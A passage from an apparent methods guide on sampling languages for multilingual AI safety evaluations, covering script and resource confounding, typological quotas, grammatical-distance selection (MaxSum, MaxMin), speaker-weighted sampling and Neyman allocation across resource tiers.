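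The following sample of eight languages meets these conditions and uses the classes of Joshi and colleagues. The spare language in a cell can replace either of the others there, except that Tigrinya can replace only Amharic, because both are written in Ge'ez.

| | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Much text (classes 4 and 5) | French, Turkish; spare: Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean; spare: Russian |
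| Little text (class 2) | Swahili, Hausa; spare: Zulu | Amharic, Lao; spare: Tigrinya **(hard to fill)** |

The top row combines two classes because the Latin-script languages in class 5 (English, French, German and Spanish) all belong to one family, so using class 5 alone would confound script with family in that cell. In the bottom row, Hausa and Amharic are a particularly useful pair because they belong to the same family.

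The cell for languages with little text and a non-Latin script is hard to fill because translators are scarce and the evaluation needs a judge that works in each language. The low agreement on Amharic in TukaBench shows that finding a judge can be the harder part. The cell is even harder to fill in classes 0 and 1, because many languages that recently gained a writing system use Latin letters. Dzongkha in Bhutan and Santali in India are candidates, but an evaluator may find no qualified translator for either. Filling an empty cell with a language that has more text, such as Hindi, would again confound the effect of script with the effect of data.

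Eight languages can reveal only a large effect. If the unsafe rates of languages in the same cell have a standard deviation of σ, and each cell has n languages, the standard error of the script effect is

σ / √n

With a standard deviation of 5 points and two languages per cell, the standard error of the script effect is 3.5 points. The estimated effect would have to be about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, because the cells are so small. Four languages per cell would lower this threshold to between 5 and 6 points, but would take 16 languages. Detecting an interaction between script and data is harder, because its standard error is twice as large.

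A team that can test only ten languages may not want to use eight of them to separate the effect of script from the effect of data. It can avoid the worst confounding by including at least one Latin-script language and one language in another script in every tier. This would prevent a whole tier from differing in script from the next, as happened in 2023, but it wouldn't measure the effect of script.

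### Testing both scripts directly

Evaluators can test the effect of script directly in a language that is ordinarily written in two scripts. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a simple program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin, so the evaluator can send each prompt in both forms while keeping the language, wording and translator the same. Both forms also have plenty of text online, so differences in data are less likely to distort the comparison than they would be with romanised Bengali. Hindi and Urdu are a less exact pair. In everyday speech they are close to being one language in two scripts, but their formal vocabularies differ.

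Because the prompts come in pairs, the evaluator should count the ones on which the model behaved differently. Kabir and colleagues used McNemar's test for this. If b prompts got an unsafe answer only in Latin letters and c prompts only in Cyrillic, the test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If script makes no difference, the test result exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. Suppose a model receives 200 Serbian prompts, each in both scripts. It gives unsafe answers to 20 prompts only when they are written in Latin letters and to 8 only when they are written in Cyrillic. The unsafe rates differ by 6 points and the test result is 4.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This finding would apply only to Serbian and that model. Testing a few more languages with two scripts would show whether it is more general.

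For languages that people often romanise, the evaluator also needs both forms to describe ordinary use. As with messages that mix two languages, one entry in the sampling frame is enough. The evaluator can test the same prompts in each form and weight the results by how often people use each one. If 56 percent of Bengali prompts arrived in Latin letters, the same share as at the Indian health organisation, the models tested by Kabir and colleagues would miss

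(0.44 × 47.0%) + (0.56 × 63.4%) = 56.2%

of the unsafe ones. A test in Bengali script alone would report 47.0 percent.

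## Spreading the sample over families, regions and grammars

An evaluator who sorts languages only by tier and script could still fill a group with members of one family. Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba, for example, all have little text, use Latin letters and belong to the Niger-Congo family. Typologists prevent this with quotas for families, smaller groups within families, and regions. Ploeger and colleagues argue for measuring how much languages differ in grammar and choosing ones that differ widely.

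### Quotas from family trees

The simplest quota, one language per family, gives Basque the same weight as Niger-Congo, which has more than 1,000 languages. A quota proportional to each family's number of languages instead favours a few huge families.

The *Diversity Value* method is a compromise that typologists have used since the 1990s. It scores each language family by the shape of its tree, which shows how an ancestral language split into branches and then into languages. Early splits count for more than late ones, because languages that separated long ago have had more time to grow apart. *MakeItSample* (Brigada Villa, 2025) credits the measure to Rijkhoff and Bakker and presents a program that calculates it.

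To score a family, the evaluator counts the entries at each level of its tree. The family itself is level 0, so N₀ = 1. The running score at level i is

Cᵢ = Cᵢ₋₁ + (Nᵢ − Nᵢ₋₁) × (L − (i − 1)) / L

where C₀ is 0 and L is the number of levels in the deepest tree under comparison. The Diversity Value is the average of these scores over all the levels below the top. The table works it out for two invented families with eight languages each, so L is 2.

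| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 4 branches of 2 languages | 2 branches of 4 languages |
| Level 1 (branches) | (4 − 1) × 2/2 = 3 | (2 − 1) × 2/2 = 1 |
| Level 2 (languages) | 3 + (8 − 4) × 1/2 = 5 | 1 + (8 − 2) × 1/2 = 4 |
| Diversity Value | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |

Family A scores higher because more of its splitting happened at the first level, where each extra branch adds a full point. At the second level, each extra language adds only half a point. An isolate has no splits and would score 0, so the method gives it a value of 1, the same as a family of two languages.

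Suppose the frame consists of these two families and one isolate, and the evaluator wants six languages. Each family and the isolate first get one place. The isolate has only one language, so the other three places go to A and B in the ratio 4 to 2.5, which rounds to two and one. In total, family A gets three languages, family B two and the isolate one. The evaluator then divides each family's places among its branches in the same way, and so picks one language from each branch of family B.

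Brigada Villa's program draws at random, using the Diversity Values as weights, instead of rounding as this example does. An evaluator can estimate each language's chance of selection by running the program many times and counting how often the language comes up. The evaluator needs these estimates to calculate a margin of error for the frame.

The method has less effect on small samples. Ploeger and colleagues count 215 families in the Glottolog classification they use. If a sample has fewer places than there are families, no family gets a second language, and the Diversity Values affect only which families are included. The values matter more in a typical safety frame, where a few large families supply most of the testable languages.

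The result also depends on which classification of language families the evaluator uses. In a sample of 150 languages, the method gives Niger-Congo 12 places under the 2005 edition of Ethnologue, another catalogue of languages. Glottolog's nearest equivalent, Atlantic-Congo, gets one, because Glottolog lists so many small families that no family gets a second place. In 1997, the linguist R. M. W. Dixon doubted that anyone had shown Niger-Congo to be a family.

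### Quotas from genera and regions

The *Genus-Macroarea* method works with smaller groups, called genera. Dryer introduced the genus in 1989 as a unit of roughly equal age everywhere, so that a group in Europe would be comparable with one in New Guinea. The languages of a genus, such as Germanic, should have started to diverge no more than about 4,000 years ago. WALS counts an isolate as a family with one genus and one language.

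The evaluator divides the sample among macroareas in proportion to the number of genera in each, and takes at most one language from any genus. *A language sample for a typological study of caritives* describes the same approach in a project on how languages express the meaning "without". The linguists listed 660 genera in six macroareas and planned a sample of 100 to 200 languages. Within these limits, they preferred languages with good grammars, dictionaries and collections of texts.

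A safety team could likewise choose the language in each genus with the best translators and the most reliable judge. This makes the sample partly one of convenience and will tend to favour the largest language in each genus, but the team can no longer fill the list with European languages.

The next table divides 20 places among the macroareas. All the counts are invented. The world column has 600 genera, so each macroarea gets one place for every 30 genera, and the leftover places go to the macroareas with the largest remainders.

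| Macroarea | Genera in the world | Places | Genera with a testable language | Places if only these count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 84 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Eurasia | 69 | 2 | 25 | 9 |
| Southeast Asia and Oceania | 57 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Australia and New Guinea | 174 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| North America | 111 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| South America | 105 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The allocations differ because the first is based on the universe and the second on the frame. The first gives six places to Australia and New Guinea, where only one genus has a testable language, and four to North America, where only three genera do. The evaluator can therefore fill only 14 of the 20 places. The second allocation fills all 20, but gives almost half to Eurasia and none to Australia and New Guinea.

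The evaluator should calculate the first allocation even if it is impossible to fill, and publish the shortfall. The six spare places can then go to other regions, as long as the report says so. If the evaluator calculates only the second allocation, the sample looks complete and readers can't see that a whole macroarea is missing.

This kind of check would have revealed a large gap in earlier research. In their 2024 survey of 110 papers that claim typological diversity, Ploeger and colleagues found that several European languages each appeared in more than 50 papers, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than 10.

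Macroareas also have competing definitions. The table uses Dryer's six, which place Mandarin in Southeast Asia and Oceania. Glottolog uses a different six and puts Mandarin in Eurasia.

### Family or genus

German and French belong to different genera, Germanic and Romance, but to the same family, Indo-European. A rule of one language per genus therefore allows both, while a rule of one per family allows only one. Two of the safety benchmarks described earlier show that the level of grouping also changes how varied a sample appears.

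| Benchmark | Languages | Genera | Families | Macroareas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaGuardBench | French, German, Turkish, Swahili, Amharic | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AIR-BENCH Live | English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One could correctly count five, four or two groups in LinguaGuardBench, depending on the level of classification. Anyone reporting how many groups a sample spans therefore needs to name the level.

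Ploeger and colleagues use a standard set of syntactic distances to show how much grammar differs at each level. Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, which is in the same genus, 0.59 from Spanish, which is in another genus of the same family, and 0.69 from Japanese, which is in another family. Most of the increase comes with leaving the genus, but these are just three pairs, and other families may look different.

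For a safety test, a limit of one language per genus is usually more practical than one per family. English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Farsi are all Indo-European, and a developer with users in all five will not agree to test only one. The genus limit still rules out samples such as Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. An evaluator can also cap each family at, for example, a third of the sample.

### How well family predicts grammar

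Both quota methods assume that unrelated languages differ more than related ones. Typologists have a good reason to rely on this assumption, because they study grammar. Choosing languages for their word orders and then counting word orders would be circular. A safety evaluator measures unsafe rates, so Ploeger and colleagues see no such objection to choosing languages directly by their grammar.

They tested the assumption with Grambank, the database of grammatical features. For 32.42 percent of its 2,467 language varieties, the variety with the most matching features was in another family. Languages can become similar through contact or by chance, and related languages can diverge over a few thousand years.

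An isolate's closest match has to be in another family, but Grambank has only about 100 isolates, so they account for only about 4 of the 32 percentage points. Gaps in the data may account for more, because a poorly described language can match a distant one by accident. In the other two thirds of cases, the closest match was in the same family, which is far better than chance when there are more than 200 families. Family is therefore a useful guide to grammar, but an unreliable one for any particular pair of languages.

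Ploeger and colleagues also report that in most of the 25 largest families, languages share on average fewer than 60 percent of their feature values. Missing features probably lowered these figures, which makes them weaker evidence of diversity within families. Twenty languages drawn at random from the better-described part of Grambank shared 66 percent, and languages in the same family are unlikely to be less alike than languages drawn at random.

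### Measuring the distance between grammars

The alternative that Ploeger and colleagues propose starts by turning each grammar into a list of numbers. Most of Grambank's features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a language has articles. A yes becomes 1, a no becomes 0, and an unknown answer stays blank. After some recoding of the word-order features, each language has a list of 209 values. The distance between languages a and b is

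√[ (d / s) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ]

where d is the total number of features and s is the number that linguists have described in both languages. The sum covers only those s features. Each one adds 1 if the languages differ and 0 if they agree.

Suppose there were ten features, eight described in both languages, and the languages differed on two of those eight. The distance would be √(10/8 × 2), or about 1.58. Without the factor of 10/8 it would be 1.41, and poorly described languages would look too similar to everything else. Using this factor amounts to assuming that the two languages differ as often on the undescribed features as on the described ones. That is reasonable when a few features are missing but not when most are, so Ploeger and colleagues drop languages with large gaps. They then rescale all the distances to run from 0 to 1.

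The formula counts every feature equally, regardless of whether it affects how a language model processes text. Whether a language has articles counts as much as whether it can express a whole sentence in one word. Grambank avoids features that logically imply each other, but some still tend to occur together, so the distance in effect gives extra weight to whatever those features have in common.

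### MaxSum and MaxMin

Once every pair of languages has a distance, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing a set. Ploeger and colleagues offer two. *MaxSum* is designed to maximize the sum of all the distances within the sample, which suits a variety sample. *MaxMin* is designed to maximize the smallest distance within the sample, so that no two languages are close. This suits a probability sample in the typologists' sense.

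The following distances between five languages are invented, and the evaluator wants to choose three.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both methods start with A, the language with the largest total distance from all the others, and then add B, the language furthest from A. They differ from the third choice onwards.

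| Candidate | Distance from A plus distance from B | Smaller of the two distances |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.4 |

MaxSum adds C, which is quite similar to B but so different from A that it has the largest sum of distances. MaxMin adds D, which has the largest minimum distance. For a bigger sample, the evaluator repeats the last step, each time comparing the remaining candidates with all the languages chosen so far.

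Choosing one language at a time is a shortcut that doesn't always find the best set. Ploeger and colleagues tried checking every combination, but the program never finished. A safety evaluator with a small frame may not need the shortcut, because an ordinary computer can compare all of the about 30 million ways to choose ten languages from 30.

Given the same distances, each method always picks the same languages. This leaves an evaluator less room to steer the choice than a family quota, which doesn't specify which member to take. But most languages in the frame then have no chance of selection, so the evaluator can't calculate a margin of error as with a random draw. A slight change in the frame can also change the sample a good deal. If A lost its translator, both methods would pick B and E first, although neither sample included E before.

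The methods tend to select unusual languages, so the sampling frame has to rule out unreasonable choices. Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find the language that would add the most grammatical variety to each of five existing benchmarks. For three of them, including FLORES-200, that language was Tariana, which is spoken in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon. They don't recommend adding Tariana to every benchmark. In another trial, they considered only languages that people had offered to annotate for a collection of parsed sentences, and the method selected Seri, a language isolate.

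Adding a language increases the variety of a small benchmark much more than that of a large one. Ploeger and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is 1 when a sample splits evenly between yes and no on every feature. Adding Tariana raised the entropy of XCOPA, a reasoning benchmark with 11 languages, from 0.599 to 0.667, but raised that of FLORES-200 only from 0.717 to 0.721. An evaluator with an existing list of ten languages could use MaxSum in the same way to choose an eleventh.

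### How the methods compare

Ploeger and colleagues first compared samples of 20 languages by the average grammatical distance between the languages in each. The average was 0.72 for a convenience sample, 0.75 for a simple random draw, 0.75 for a random draw spread over families and 0.76 for one spread over genera. MaxMin reached 0.84 and MaxSum 0.86, as expected, since both methods choose languages by these same distances. The more informative result is that spreading the draw over families hardly increased grammatical variety compared with a simple random draw.

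A sample should give a result close to the one for the whole frame, and Ploeger and colleagues tested this with two tasks, one of which was sorting Bible verses by topic. On that task, the base version of XLM-R averaged 11.0 percent over all 1,506 languages, compared with 56.8 percent on the convenience sample, 13.8 percent on the MaxMin sample and 7.7 percent on the MaxSum sample. Random draws spread over genera averaged 11.0 percent, the same as the full set of languages.

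The other task was translation into English from the FLORES-200 languages that use Latin script. Across all these languages, Meta's NLLB model had an average BLEU score of 32.69, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. The convenience sample gave 46.64, MaxMin 31.52 and MaxSum 30.05. Random draws spread over families averaged 32.74, closer to the full average than any other method.

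These averages flatter the random methods, however. Each is the mean of ten draws, and an evaluator will make only one. A single draw can be well off even if the draws are right on average. The typical error of one draw is roughly

√(b² + v²)

where b is the difference between the average draw and the full average, and v is the standard deviation between draws. For XLM-R base with draws spread over genera, b is 0 and v is 2.8, so a single draw would typically be off by 2.8 points. MaxMin was off by the same amount. The next table applies this calculation to all the published results. It gives the error in points for the three methods that always pick the same languages, and the typical error of one draw for the others.

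| Test | Convenience | MaxSum | MaxMin | One draw over families | One draw over genera | One simple random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, mBERT | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Topics, XLM-R base | 45.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Topics, XLM-R large | 49.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Topics, Glot500-m | 40.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Translation, NLLB | 14.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

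Convenience samples were off by 14 to 50 points, while every other method was off by less than 5. Even 20 languages drawn at random, without regard to family or grammar, would have been far more accurate than the 20 most popular ones.

The evidence for choosing languages by grammatical distance rather than by family quota is mixed. MaxMin did much better than either quota for mBERT and Glot500-m, but slightly worse than the family quota for both versions of XLM-R. In translation, MaxMin and the two quotas were about equal. Genus quotas beat a simple random draw in every test, so they are worth the small effort. MaxSum had larger errors than MaxMin throughout, but its estimates were always too low rather than too high. Ploeger and colleagues recommend it when the evaluator wants a cautious, near-worst-case figure.

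The topic results may also depend on very few languages. Random guessing among six topics would be right about 17 percent of the time, so the models had little or no ability in most of the 1,506 languages. Replacing a language that scores 8 percent with one that scores 57 raises the average of a sample of 20 by about 2.5 points. Two or three such languages could explain the whole gap between MaxMin and MaxSum for XLM-R base, and whether a method includes them may have little to do with grammar.

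A third comparison ran four tokenizers on Bible verses in 571 languages with Latin script. The tokenizers cut the verses into noticeably fewer pieces in the convenience languages than in the full set. The MaxMin sample came closer to the full set's average and spread. A convenience sample can therefore also make a model look faster to use than it is for most languages, and cheaper, since companies often charge by the token.

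### Whether the results carry over to safety

All of these tests measured capability, or how well a model or tokenizer handles a language. A model that handles a language poorly scores low on topics and translation, but its unsafe rate may be high or low, depending on how often it deflects. MaxSum tends to pick the languages that models handle worst, so its sample could produce many deflected responses. The average unsafe rate would then be a low estimate, although a team looking for failures would want a high one.

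The results also don't show that unusual grammar causes the difficulty, because many of the languages furthest from the rest, like Tariana, have almost no text online. Grammar and amount of text are confounded here, just as script and amount of text are in the safety benchmarks.

The results of Yong and colleagues offer a rough check on whether family is a good basis for strata. Their twelve languages other than English come from seven families. The unsafe rates of the five Indo-European ones run from 0.6 percent (Italian) to 43.1 percent (Scots Gaelic), which is most of the range in the test. Differences between families account for 62 percent of the variation under the formula used earlier for resource tiers, but random groups of the same sizes would average 55 percent. For the tiers, the figures were 73 and 18 percent, so for GPT-4 in 2023 the amount of text available in a language was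 a much better basis for strata than family.

This check is weak because five of the seven families had only one language each. A better check would include several languages from each family at a similar resource level. Benchmarks such as *IndicJR*, which covers Indo-European and Dravidian languages of South Asia, come closer.

To test whether unsafe rates differ more between languages with less similar grammars, an evaluator could record the grammatical distance and the difference in unsafe rates for every pair of tested languages, then calculate the correlation. Ten languages make 45 pairs, but many pairs share a language, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. The evaluator should instead shuffle the unsafe rates among the languages several thousand times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the real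 one. Repeating this within a single resource tier would help rule out differences in the amount of text as the explanation.

Grammatical databases leave out some likely causes of unsafe answers. Grambank has no information on culture, as Ploeger and colleagues point out, yet culture affects which requests are harmful and how people phrase them. Word-order data would not have predicted the polite Farsi refusals that confused the judge in the joint test. Grambank also doesn't record which languages a developer used in safety training. A model could be much safer in one of two languages with nearly identical grammars if the developer trained it to refuse only in that language.

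### Using families and genera in a small safety sample

Tiers have better support than families as a predictor of unsafe rates, so an evaluator should fix the tiers and scripts first, then use genealogy to choose languages within them. An example is the eight-language sample proposed earlier for separating script from data, which consists of French, Turkish, Arabic, Korean, Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Lao.

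Arabic and Amharic both belong to the Semitic genus, so the sample breaks the rule of one language per genus. Replacing Arabic with Russian, the spare for its cell, brings the sample to eight genera in six families. French and Russian now share a family, as do Hausa and Amharic. The pairing of Hausa and Amharic is deliberate, because scripts are better compared using related languages. Zulu, the spare for Swahili and Hausa, is a Bantu language like Swahili, so it can replace Swahili but should not replace Hausa.

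If several languages fit a cell equally well, MaxMin is a sensible way to choose between them. The evaluator picks the candidate whose nearest neighbour in the existing sample is furthest away. This only requires looking up the distances, and it prevents the evaluator from choosing a language because it is familiar.

The revised sample still has no language from the Americas, Australia or New Guinea. If the budget allows a ninth language, Guarani would add South America and a seventh family. GPT-4 deflected most of the Guarani prompts in 2023, so the evaluator should first check that the newer model understands Guarani.

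## Counting speakers and dividing the budget

Spanish has about 560 million speakers and Paraguayan Guarani about 6 million, but a quota of one language per genus gives each one place. That is reasonable if the safety claim is about languages, but Spanish should count for far more if the claim is about people. The evaluator has to choose between these claims before dividing the budget, because the choice affects how many languages to take from each tier and how to average the results.

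### First-language and second-language counts

A count of speakers may include only people who grew up with a language (first-language speakers) or also those who learned it later (second-language speakers). Ethnologue's 2026 figures, in millions, show how much the two counts differ.

| Language | First language | Second language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 372 | 1,121 | 1,493 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0 | 335 | 335 |
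| Indonesian | 78 | 177 | 255 |
| Japanese | 124 | 2 | 126 |
| Swahili | 4 | 91 | 95 |

Total speakers are usually a better basis for a safety test than first-language speakers, since people can write to a chatbot in any language they know. Japanese has 31 times as many first-language speakers as Swahili, but only a third more speakers in total. Modern Standard Arabic has no first-language speakers, because people learn it at school, so a selection based on first languages would never include it. Totals count a person once for every language they speak, so they add up to more than the world's population.

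Sources also disagree on how many first-language speakers a language has. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) lists 550 million for English and 200 million for Indonesian, and the Indonesian figure is more than twice Ethnologue's. The gap probably depends on how each source classifies people who grew up speaking both Indonesian and a regional language such as Javanese. For Korean, the paper lists 52 million, roughly the population of South Korea alone, while Ethnologue lists 82 million.

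Speaker counts sometimes differ because sources draw the boundaries between languages differently. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, gives Cusco-Collao Quechua fewer than 1 million speakers. Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million native speakers of all Quechua varieties, and the whole Quechuan group has about 7 million. If the sampling frame lists only the Cusco variety, the evaluator should use the count for that variety.

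*QQ* (2026), a toolkit that merges language catalogues, lets the user settle such conflicts by ranking the sources in advance or by deciding each case by hand. Ranking is safer for an evaluator because it prevents them from picking whichever count favours a convenient language.

### Large languages with little text

A large population doesn't guarantee much text. Ranathunga and de Silva grouped 6,420 languages by population and vitality (how secure a language is). "Institutional" languages have support from bodies such as schools and governments, while "stable" ones are in everyday use without that support. In late 2021, Wikipedia existed in 145 of the 217 large institutional languages but in only 24 of the 133 large stable ones (18 percent). Even mid-sized institutional languages had a higher share, at 22 percent.

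The amount of text also varied widely among the large institutional languages. Ranathunga and de Silva found a correlation of 0.56 between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and the economic output of its speakers. Economic output therefore seems to matter, but a correlation of that size would account for only about a third of the variation.

Some of the 30 languages in M-GATE have few web pages for their number of speakers. Basque has 750,000 speakers and Tamil has 85 million, but each has 0.049 percent of the pages in Common Crawl. Tamil's true share may be higher, because the software that identifies languages probably undercounts some non-Latin scripts. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and only 0.010 percent of the pages. Burkert and colleagues put it in their lowest tier, explaining that the Philippine web is mostly in English.

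Joshi and colleagues did not use population to define their classes, so class 1 includes both Gujarati, with 56 million first-language speakers, and Gorontalo, an Indonesian language with 1 million. An evaluator who cares about both population and available text has to record them separately.

### Speakers who use the model

Someone who speaks a language may never use a chatbot, or may write to one in English. Malay Mail (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in developing countries. Internet access explains part of the gap. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that 12 percent of Zambia's population uses AI, but 34 percent of Zambians who are online do.

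Language also seems to affect AI use. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) compared 147 economies and found that, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the share of people using AI was about 20 percent lower where low-resource languages dominate.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) provides the best evidence on which languages people choose. It examines 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, drawn from up to 250 regular users in each country. Most languages, including Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were almost absent. In Asia and Africa, the share of users writing mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population who knew English.

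Use of a language was generally low and flat until models scored about 65 on a multilingual knowledge test, then rose with the score. This fits the idea that people avoid languages a model handles badly, but Daepp and Slaughter don't claim to have shown the cause. Their data also predate large improvements in the models, and because they treated countries equally, their sample doesn't represent overall use.

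Public collections of chatbot conversations differ in their mix of languages. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a site where people compare chatbots and found 76.3 percent in English and only one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users had shared from five services, of which 61.8 percent are in English and 18.0 percent in Japanese. Weights based on either collection would represent few people beyond that collection's users.

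A rough estimate of the users in a language is

speakers × share who use AI × share of those who write to it in that language

In an invented example, language A has 50 million speakers, of whom 12 percent use AI, and one in ten of those users writes to it in A. Language B has 10 million speakers, of whom 40 percent use AI, and nine in ten of those users write to it in B. Language A has five times as many speakers, but 0.6 million people write to AI in A, compared with 3.6 million in B.

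User counts are the right weights for estimating how much harm a model does now, if the developer's logs are good enough to provide them. They are a worse basis for choosing which languages to test, because few people will use a model in a language it handles badly. Selecting by users would leave that language out of the test until the model had improved and people had started using it. Speaker counts have other faults, but they don't depend on how well the model works.

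### Selecting in proportion to speakers

An evaluator who wants a figure for people can give each language a chance of selection proportional to its number of speakers. Survey statisticians call this sampling with probability proportional to size. If language i has xᵢ speakers and the evaluator wants n languages, its chance is

πᵢ = n × xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

where N is the number of languages in the frame. For a very large language the result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The evaluator then includes that language with certainty, removes it from the list, and recalculates the chances for the remaining places.

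The ten languages in M-GATE's top tier have 4,435 million speakers in total. If the evaluator wants four of them, English gets 4 × 1,500 / 4,435 = 1.35, which is above 1, so it is certain to be selected. Chinese gets 0.99, just under 1. Once English is removed, three places remain for languages with 2,935 million speakers in total. Chinese then rises to 1.12 and is also certain to be selected, which leaves two places for the other eight languages.

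| Language | Speakers (millions) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | Certain |
| Chinese | 1,100 | Certain |
| Spanish | 560 | 61% |
| Arabic | 370 | 40% |
| French | 310 | 34% |
| Portuguese | 215 | 23% |
| German | 135 | 15% |
| Japanese | 125 | 14% |
| Korean | 80 | 9% |
| Polish | 40 | 4% |

The type of speaker count can greatly affect a language's chance of selection. With first-language counts, English's chance would fall from 100 to 74 percent, and Arabic would have no chance.

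Nutrition International's *Examples of cluster selection using probability proportional to size* describes a simple way to make the draw. The evaluator divides the total number of speakers by the number of places to get an interval, here 1,835 million / 2, rounded down to 917 million. A computer picks a random starting point between 1 and 917 million, say 700 million. The evaluator then adds up speakers down the list and selects the languages at which the running total passes 700 million and 1,617 million (700 + 917). In the order of the table, these are Arabic and Japanese.

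The order of the list affects which languages are drawn together. When the languages are listed by size, Spanish comes up with French or Portuguese in 57 percent of draws. If the evaluator instead lists the three Romance languages together, followed by German, Polish, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, two Romance languages come up together in only 18 percent. This order spreads the sample over families without changing any language's own chance of being drawn.

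Because the draw already favours large languages, the evaluator should not weight the two drawn languages by their speakers again. Each of them represents half of the 1,835 million, whichever two they are. With r for the unsafe rate, the average for speakers is

(1,500 × r_English + 1,100 × r_Chinese + 917.5 × r_Arabic + 917.5 × r_Japanese) / 4,435

The same sample is poorly suited to estimating an average over languages. The evaluator would have to weight each language's result by the inverse of its chance of selection. That weight is 1.6 for Spanish and 23 for Polish, so if the draw happened to include Polish, the average would depend mostly on the Polish result.

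Selecting languages by number of speakers favors the largest ones. According to Alastruey and colleagues, slightly less than half of the world's people have one of the 20 largest languages as their first language, and 88 percent use one of the 200 largest as a first or second language. The remaining 12 percent are about a billion people, and a sample drawn in proportion to speakers will rarely include their languages.

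### Dividing 20 languages among three tiers

In an invented example, a frame has 200 languages: 20 in a high tier, 40 in a medium tier and 140 in a low tier. The budget covers 20 of them. There are three standard ways to divide those 20 among the tiers.

*Equal allocation* gives every tier the same number. With H tiers, each gets

nₜ = n / H

which is 6.7 here, or 7, 7 and 6. This suits a comparison between tiers.

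*Proportional allocation* follows the size of the tiers. If Nₜ is the number of languages in tier t and N is the number in the whole frame, then

nₜ = n × Nₜ / N

which gives 2, 4 and 14.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, also takes account of how much the languages in a tier differ from each other. If all the languages in a tier had the same unsafe rate, testing one would be enough. The more they differ, the more of them the evaluator needs. With Sₜ for the standard deviation of the unsafe rates in tier t, the formula is

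nₜ = n × NₜSₜ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + N₃S₃)

The evaluator has to guess the standard deviations before the test, usually from an earlier one. In the 2023 results of Yong and colleagues, the standard deviations were about 2.5 points in the high tier, 4.7 in the medium tier and 16.3 in the low tier, which also had by far the highest average. Multiplying each by the number of languages in its tier gives 50, 188 and 2,282, so the formula allots the tiers 0.4, 1.5 and 18.1 languages.

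Nobody can test 0.4 of a language, and rounding can give a worse result than necessary. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, solves this by handing out places one at a time. Every tier first gets two, since an evaluator can't estimate the spread within a tier from a single language. Each further place goes to the tier with the largest value of

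NₜSₜ / √(nₜ(nₜ + 1))

where nₜ is the number of places the tier already has. The medium tier's claim to a third language is 188 / √6, or 77. The low tier's claim to a sixteenth is 2,282 / √240, or 147. So the low tier gets all 14 spare places, and the allocation is 2, 2 and 16.

The calculation so far counts all languages equally. If the claim is about speakers instead, the evaluator replaces the number of languages in each tier with the tier's share of speakers. If those shares are 70 percent for the high tier, 20 percent for the medium tier and 10 percent for the low tier (again invented), the products become 1.75, 0.94 and 1.63, and Wright's method gives 8, 4 and 8.

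Counting speakers instead of languages changes the tiers' weights but not their spreads. The low tier has 70 percent of the languages but only 10 percent of the speakers, so an error there affects an average over people much less than an average over languages. The tier still gets 8 places because its rates vary so much. The overall unsafe rate also depends on the weights. With GPT-4's average rate in each tier in 2023, it would be 26.7 percent counting languages equally and 7.5 percent counting speakers equally.

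The next table compares the allocations by their standard errors, in percentage points. For each average, the standard error is roughly

√(W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂ + W₃²S₃²/n₃)

where Wₜ is the tier's share of languages or of speakers. This ignores the error from using a limited number of prompts and a small correction for drawing from a short list.

| Allocation | High, medium, low | Error, languages count equally | Error, speakers count equally |
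|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7, 7, 6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Proportional to languages | 2, 4, 14 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Proportional to speakers | 14, 4, 2 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Neyman, for languages | 2, 2, 16 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Neyman, for speakers | 8, 4, 8 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| A compromise | 4, 4, 12 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

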